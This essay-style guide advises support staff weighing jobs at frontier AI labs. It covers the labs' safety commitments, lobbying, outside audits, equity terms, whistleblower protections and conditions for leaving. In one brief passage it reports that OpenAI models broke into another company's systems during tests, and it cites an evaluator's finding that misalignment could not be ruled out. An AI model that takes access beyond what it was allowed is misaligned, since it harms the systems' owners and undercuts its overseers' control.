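On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

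*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. They include winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, as well as Christopher Kutz, who wrote *Complicity*. Campaigners for a pause signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world.

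Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The amended share filings and the company's policy confirm most of the first two charges. The third is more disputed because Anthropic also helped to pass SB 53.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement, but Amodei addressed many of the same points in his reply to Calvin a month earlier. He said that the company needed flexibility in its safety policy, that its computing deals were ordinary business, and that it had made some mistakes in Washington.

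The statement is useful to an applicant who would work only at a lab that won't gamble with people's lives, because it lists many well-informed people who think Anthropic doesn't qualify. It is much less useful to someone choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and single Anthropic out because it presents itself as the safe one. The signatories also want different things, and Verdon and the pause campaigners would probably disagree about whether it would be better for Anthropic to move more slowly.

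### Which promises have the labs kept?

The best evidence about a lab is what it did when safety conflicted with money or speed, because a promise is easy to keep when it requires no sacrifice.

The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models became more capable than it could safely handle. Version 3, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company replaced it with roadmaps of safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The company announced the change, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained it to Time magazine.

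There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change to its promise to stop. If one lab stops and the others don't, the world loses the most careful competitor and gains little time. But competitors were always likely to be racing when Anthropic had to keep the promise, and the promise was valuable because it would bind the company even then. A payroll manager who joined in 2025 because of the promise no longer has that reason to stay.

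The company had retreated before. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it was desirable to push towards self-improving AI. Carlsmith reports that some early investors had the impression that the company had committed not to push the frontier. He adds that it did take costly steps to avoid doing so, which suggests to him that it was sincerely reluctant but later gave in.

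Anthropic has also made sacrifices since February. Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Both would directly change what a support worker's effort produces. If the reliability engineer's cluster runs safety experiments for a month instead of pretraining, his work that month mostly helps safety.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. Critics say it broke its promise to give a safety team computing power. In 2026, its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during tests, and OpenAI paused some training to investigate. But Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

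In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh considers this a true olive branch. The rate at which the loss falls shows roughly how fast a lab's models are improving, so labs could use it to check that everyone is keeping to an agreed pace. Zarkesh notes that OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. He also notes that OpenAI may expect a pacing rule based on loss to favour it, and that loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

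OpenAI's and Anthropic's reputations no longer predict every decision they make. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when both companies released models in September, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Fewer interventions could mean weaker protection or just fewer false alarms. To tell which, an applicant would need to know how many dangerous requests still got through.

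Google DeepMind is harder to judge by its promises because neither its safety framework nor its head's support for pacing has yet required it to give up much in public. Google also supplies Anthropic with cloud computing and chips, so someone who helps Google succeed may be speeding up two frontier labs.

### Where the money and lobbying go

Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip team and the large amount of computing power it uses to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. Both can be right. The deals aren't evidence of bad faith, but they do show a salesperson what extra revenue at Anthropic mostly pays for.

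The company's lobbying record is mixed. It helped SB 53 become law, but in 2026 it gave some congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin thinks the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft only turned some of the company's published ideas into legal language and didn't include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are normally asking for what is in it. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled it better.

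Taking a stand that hurts a company can also benefit it. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* notes that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House, including the one over autonomous weapons, improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. The same article describes a case that looks worse, in which Anthropic dismissed White House concerns that people could get around the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, and the government then imposed export controls on one of its most powerful models.

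How you judge some of these acts depends on what you think the main danger is. Anthropic supports American export controls on AI technology, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Someone who fears that a Chinese lab will get ahead will count Anthropic's support in its favour. Zarkesh, who thinks the company's hawkish attitude to China has made international cooperation harder, might count it against the company.

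### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators can check what a lab says about itself if the lab gives them enough access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. These assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

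Better access doesn't always produce a reassuring answer. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the company's July models was probably low, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to do much worse, and only secondarily because of the company's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". As models improve, their limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance, and work that speeds up the improvement means that safety will depend on the safeguards sooner.

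Access can also depend on the evaluator. According to City AM, the Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A British official said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Benton, who now works on the evaluators' side, thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has not had an incident as serious as OpenAI's at Hugging Face.

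This evidence makes a fair case that Anthropic has given up more for safety than OpenAI has, but a much weaker case that making Anthropic slightly faster reduces the risk. Its best contributions came from being at the frontier and from particular decisions about laws, safeguards and access. A payroll manager or a salesperson adds to the company's speed and budget but has little influence on those decisions. Anyone worried about AGI who takes such a job at Anthropic is therefore betting that its decision-makers will choose safety when that requires a large sacrifice, now that the company has withdrawn its promise to stop even if its competitors don't.

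An applicant to Google DeepMind may soon have more evidence for judging the company. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. By January, applicants can ask each lab which auditors it hired, what they may see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

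## Weighing the job, setting limits and knowing when to leave

An applicant who doubts that a lab's success is good for the world may still have reasons to work there. She could learn skills that a safety organisation needs, give away part of her pay, influence the company, or free its safety staff to do more research. People mostly make these arguments about researchers, and the arguments are often weaker for someone who runs payroll or repairs clusters.

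### Skills, donations and help for safety staff

80,000 Hours rates frontier labs among the best places to learn about AI, and says any fast-growing, high-performing team teaches people how to get things done. Someone who ran payroll while Anthropic grew from about 940 people to 5,300 could be very useful to a safety nonprofit growing from 30 to 100, but she could learn much of this at any fast-growing company. The cluster reliability engineer learns rarer skills, though an evaluation organization that rents a few hundred GPUs has less use for someone who can keep 100,000 running.

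Time at the lab also takes time away from work elsewhere. Suppose the engineer could work at an evaluator for the next seven years, or spend two years at a lab and then five at the evaluator. The lab would have to make him 1.4 times as useful (7/5) for the second plan to match the first. If there is only an even chance that he ever leaves the lab, it would have to make him 2.8 times as useful. The second plan makes more sense for someone who can't get the evaluator job yet.

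80,000 Hours doesn't rule out doing some harm now to do more good later, but it is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts. It also warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still holds shares in a lab.

Those shares are the main reason to think support staff could give a lot away. In June, Nolan (2026) reported that a stock market listing at $1 trillion or more could make hundreds of Anthropic employees millionaires. But only the extra donations count. If the payroll and office manager would earn the same salary at a bank and give away the same fraction of it, the lab job adds only what she gives from her shares.

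Suppose that is $25,000 a year. On the invented figure used earlier, reaching AGI a year sooner adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, so her 35 seconds add about a one in 90 million chance. Her gift makes up for this if safety organisations can lower the risk by one percentage point for $22.5 billion or less. Nobody knows the real price. If it is $10 billion, her gift does a little over twice as much good as her work does harm.

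Safety organisations may soon have much more money, which would make each extra dollar less useful. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the $70 to $78 a share that the company expected in November, the pledges are worth roughly $100 billion. If a twentieth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $5 billion. It might then need people who can hire staff and manage budgets more than it needs money, and the payroll manager could do more good with her skills than with her $25,000.

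The argument about freeing up safety staff's time applies to the safety team's operations manager but hardly at all to the payroll manager. If researchers' time divides the way Anthropic's research compute did in one week of July, about 6% of the 32 hours she saves each month, or about two hours, goes to safety researchers. If the runner-up for her job would have saved 28 hours, she gives safety research only about 15 minutes a month more than the runner-up would have.

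### How much say do employees have?

80,000 Hours thinks employees can push a company to behave ethically by complaining internally or, in serious cases, by resigning or reporting what they know. But it says the hope of influencing a lab shouldn't be a big reason to join one. An expert in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey suggests spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest asking for explanations and objecting, since people listen more to high performers.

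A payroll manager can follow this advice, but she usually won't be present when managers decide whether to release a model. Some support staff have more influence within their own work. A recruiter affects who gets an interview, and the safety team's operations manager argues directly for computing time.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them must have been support staff, since nearly everyone signed.

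The revolt is good evidence that employees can defeat a board when they act together, but weak evidence that they would do so for safety. 80,000 Hours points out that at Microsoft, which had offered the signatories jobs, they would no longer have been bound by the nonprofit's mission. The job offers also meant that they risked little, and the investors wanted the same outcome. Many held equity that might have lost much of its value if the company fell apart. A letter asking a lab to slow down would have none of these advantages, and the slowdown could make its signatories' own shares worth less.

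Anthropic's employees have a narrow formal vote. The company's share filing creates Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock has no economic rights and carries votes "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as "specified protections". On most other matters, a single share held by the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, chooses a majority of the directors.

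An employee who owns ordinary shares can vote those too, but normally can't outvote the founders. According to Lichtenberg, one exception is that if most of the co-founders can't agree how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders.

The employee votes may matter most in a dispute with the Trust, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, employees could help the founders weaken a body meant to hold the company to its purpose, or protect it by withholding their votes. An applicant could ask which matters her shares would let her vote on, though she would be one voter among thousands.

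### What eleven anonymous experts advised

For its survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people to summarise their thoughts on whether to accept or avoid roles that also advance capabilities. It chose people it considered especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views, and it published the 11 answers anonymously.

They divide roughly like this:

| Position | Answers | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
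| Against, with few exceptions | 3 | Safety research is too far behind and needs the time |
| Sceptical by default | 1 | The work needs a large benefit of some other kind |
| It depends | 4 | Seniority, the type of work, or its value to safety |
| Broadly in favour, with limits | 3 | One person adds little, and the skills and influence are worth more |

One of the experts in the "it depends" group suggested that a capabilities job at a major lab is worth taking if the employee can honestly improve trust between labs. For example, the employee might lower by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it after building transformative AI. An improvement of 0.1% might be too small. The expert advised people who can't tell whether they are having this effect to stay out of capabilities research. A policy adviser might conceivably meet this standard, but a payroll manager probably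 couldn't.

The survey can't show what most experts think. 80,000 Hours picked people partly because they disagreed, and it describes the answers only as a reasonable picture of the range of views. Half of the 22 people it asked didn't reply. Three (14%) are known to be against, but the figure would be 64% if all those who didn't reply agreed with them. Readers also can't check which of the experts work for a lab. The answers are also old, since 80,000 Hours used them to write the guide it published in June 2023.

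Most of the experts were thinking about researchers and engineers. The one who considered fundraising and publicity for a lab added that these jobs teach few skills that a pure safety project could use. Another gave advice that closely fits the reliability engineer, which was to avoid work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as making the training of large models more efficient, unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful precautions. He would turn down such work even if it taught him a lot.

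### How views drift

Several of the experts worried about how working at a lab changes people. One imagined someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends with the researchers, coming to admire the systems, and eventually agreeing that people exaggerate the danger. This person would never have heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

Another expert had noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and social pressure. The expert would most like to see alignment researchers spend part of their careers inside labs and part outside.

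80,000 Hours thinks a complete change of mind is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. But a smaller shift can still change whether the job seems worth doing. If an employee joins believing that a year's acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk, and two years later believes it adds 0.1 points, the harm she attributes to her job has fallen by 90%, even though the job hasn't changed.

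Support staff may be especially exposed to this. Unlike a safety researcher, a payroll manager doesn't see models misbehave in tests, and mostly hears about them at company meetings and over lunch. The people talking there chose to work at the company, and were hired partly because they believe in it, so agreement among even thousands of them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their opinions independently.

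But colleagues can also be right. Carlsmith planned to keep talking to people with different views after joining Anthropic, but he didn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something. He had already published his main views on AI, so he can compare them with what he thinks later. A payroll manager can do the same by writing one page on how dangerous she thinks AGI is, why, and what would change her mind. If her estimate of the danger has halved a year later and she can't name the evidence or argument that changed it, the change probably came from her surroundings.

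### Where else could support staff work?

80,000 Hours lists many employers that work on AI risk without building frontier models, and most of them need somebody to run the office or the computers:

- Evaluators and safety research groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and FAR AI. They need people to hire and pay researchers, and engineers to keep experiments running.
- Government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. They can't match the labs' pay and find it harder to recruit, so a good candidate may be harder to replace there.
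- Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which offer more to an operations manager than to a cluster engineer.
- Universities, and companies that build useful AI products without advancing the frontier. An engineer can keep up his technical skills at either.

Carlsmith's critics would add groups that campaign against the labs, which also need people to run their payrolls and offices. One commenter on his essay complains that he never considered opposing Anthropic, for instance by working towards an international treaty.

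Demand for outside evaluation grew in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators more access and several companies agreed to hire auditors. This is only indirect evidence of demand for support staff, but an evaluator that takes on several large companies at once will probably need more help with contracts, security and hiring. To check, an applicant can count the operations jobs that evaluators are advertising and ask how long they have been open.

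The same skills make a bigger proportional difference in a small organisation. If a payroll manager saves researchers a total of four more hours a month than the runner-up for the job would, those hours are 75 times as large a share of research time at an evaluator with 40 researchers as at a lab with 3,000.

### Three decisions

The table lists illustrative facts and beliefs for each of the three candidates. The effects on AGI's arrival take into account that the lab would otherwise hire someone else and that it has a one-in-three chance of building AGI first.

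| | Payroll and office manager | Cluster reliability engineer | Safety team's operations manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the models | Staff time | Research throughput | Protection |
| Effect on AGI's arrival | 35 seconds sooner per year | 40 minutes sooner in the first year, then 20 per year | About 16 minutes later per year |
| Runner-up | Almost as good | Slightly worse, after a three-month gap | As efficient, but a weaker advocate for the team |
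| Responsibility | Low | Higher | Low to middling, perhaps justified |
| View of the company | Slightly harmful | 60% likely to be good, but three times as harmful if bad | Undecided |
| Main benefit | $25,000 a year in extra donations | $100,000 a year in extra donations | More computing time for safety research |
| Best alternative | A bank, at the same salary | An evaluator, at half the pay | An evaluator, at similar pay |

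**The payroll and office manager should probably accept the lab job if she will donate.** Suppose $10 billion spent on safety lowers the risk by one percentage point. Her gifts then lower it by about one in 40 million a year, while her work raises it by one in 90 million. She would learn similar skills at the bank, so the choice depends on the donation. If she doesn't donate, the lab job does a little harm that the bank job wouldn't, and she should choose the bank. She could arrange to donate each time she receives shares, before she gets used to having the money.

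If she thinks it is wrong to help this company at all, no donation would resolve that objection. The bank would pay her the same salary, so she would lose only the shares by working there instead.

**The reliability engineer should decline.** Over three years he would bring AGI forward by about 80 minutes. If each year of acceleration adds the usual one percentage point of risk, that raises the chance of catastrophe by about one in 660,000. His $300,000 in donations would lower it by one in 3.3 million, offsetting only a fifth of the harm. His work is also close to model training and hard to replace, so the tests of responsibility lead to the same answer.

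A different view of the company would reverse it. With the harmful case three times as bad as the good case is good, he expects to do harm unless he is more than 75% confident that a stronger lab lowers the risk. At 90%, the expected benefit is as large as the harm he expects at 60%:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

He should then accept, unless he would reduce the risk more at the evaluator. Working at the lab could easily change his opinion of it, so he should settle on a figure before he accepts and be suspicious if that figure rises soon afterwards.

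**The operations manager should accept the job.** Suppose her team uses 1% of the lab's R&D compute and would get 2% more computing time with her than with the runner-up. With a compute elasticity of 0.6, the team would produce 1.2% more research.

The extra machines have to come from someone else at the lab. If a quarter of her team's research improves capabilities and all of the other research does, moving the machines reduces capabilities research by the equivalent of 0.015% of the lab's R&D compute. That slows the lab by about 47 minutes a year, or 16 minutes once we allow for the chance that another lab reaches AGI first. So she helps safety research and slightly slows capabilities, without having to decide whether the company as a whole does good.

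She would not have to win that argument at the evaluator. If she saved its 40 researchers four more hours a month than the evaluator's second-choice candidate would, she would raise their output by about 0.025%.

Her answer changes if the lab's runner-up would argue for computing time just as well. She might then also improve the team's output by only 0.025%, while lending the lab some of her credibility, and the evaluator would be the better choice. She can ask the head of the team who argues for its computing time now and how often they succeed.

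### Shares and exit terms

Many US technology companies give employees their shares gradually, a process called vesting. Typically, a quarter vests after one year and the rest in equal monthly parts over the next three years. Employees who leave lose any shares that haven't vested.

Suppose the payroll manager receives shares worth $400,000 on these terms. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $150,000 and gives up $250,000, or $500,000 if the share price has doubled. Leaving costs her more as the company succeeds, even if its success is what worries her. Planning to donate the shares doesn't remove the pressure, because she can tell herself that a charity needs her to stay. 80,000 Hours says some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs".

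It is safer to plan a household budget as though unvested shares were worth nothing. Carlsmith intended to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and could also afford a fall in its share price.

Exit terms can also restrict what former employees say. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith thinks was bad, but it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

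Before accepting the job, an applicant should therefore ask to see anything the company might want her to sign when she leaves. She should also ask whether the company could cancel shares she has already earned or stop her from selling them.

Carlsmith agreed on terms about public writing before he joined. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if this arrangement stopped working. A payroll manager has less bargaining power, but she can still ask for the rules in writing.

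### Who can report a danger safely?

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic backed, has protected some whistleblowers at frontier labs since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The lab may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

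The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large labs must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

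Most support staff are not in this group. The payroll manager almost certainly isn't, and the reliability engineer probably isn't unless his duties include safety incidents. The operations manager might be if she coordinates the team's safety tests, but not if she only handles its budget. That gives her a practical reason to get her safety duties into her job description.

Staff whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 forbids labs from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a payroll manager who learned of such a statement could report it. She would have much less protection if she reported something dangerous but legal. Both are California laws, so an employee in London or New York would need to check the local rules.

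### Setting limits before starting

80,000 Hours advises people who join a lab to stay in touch with others who worry about AI risk, pay attention to the effects of their work, and be ready to quit. These intentions are easy to forget, so it helps to make them specific. Each of the following safeguards can fail.

**A written description of duties.** The operations manager could write that she will spend no more than two days a month on product launches, and ask her manager to confirm it by email. Most American employers can change an employee's duties whenever they like, so the email won't prevent a change, but it will make one harder to miss.

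**Savings.** Someone who spends $6,000 a month needs $36,000 to live for six months without pay. She should keep it in cash rather than in the company's shares, and recalculate the amount after every pay rise, because spending tends to grow with income. Even with savings, a worker on an American H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country.

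**Friends outside the company.** 80,000 Hours warns against a social life in which everyone's income depends on the company's success. Outside friends can notice when an employee's views shift along with her colleagues' views. But she can't tell them confidential facts, and if they all hate the labs, they may push her to leave for equally poor reasons. At least one of them should be willing to argue either side.

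**Dated conditions for quitting.** "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because no single day will seem like the day it happened. A better version is: "If the lab releases a new frontier model before 30 June 2027 and no outside auditor has published findings on it by then, I will start applying for jobs and leave by 30 September." A friend outside the lab can check the news to see whether that condition has been met.

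Employees can still talk themselves out of such conditions. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause for reasons that many sensible people accepted, and an employee will find sensible reasons to change her conditions too. She could make it a rule to wait a month and explain the change to the friend who has a copy before she changes a condition.

**A check when duties change.** A new manager, team or product should prompt her to trace the job's effects again. The engineer might do this when his cluster switches from safety experiments to pretraining. Gradual changes won't trigger this check, so regular scheduled reviews are still necessary.

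An employee may also need to leave when nothing has gone wrong. Carlsmith thinks that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. A payroll manager won't know whether the same is true of her unless she looks, so she could apply for one job outside the labs every year, even when she is happy in her current one.
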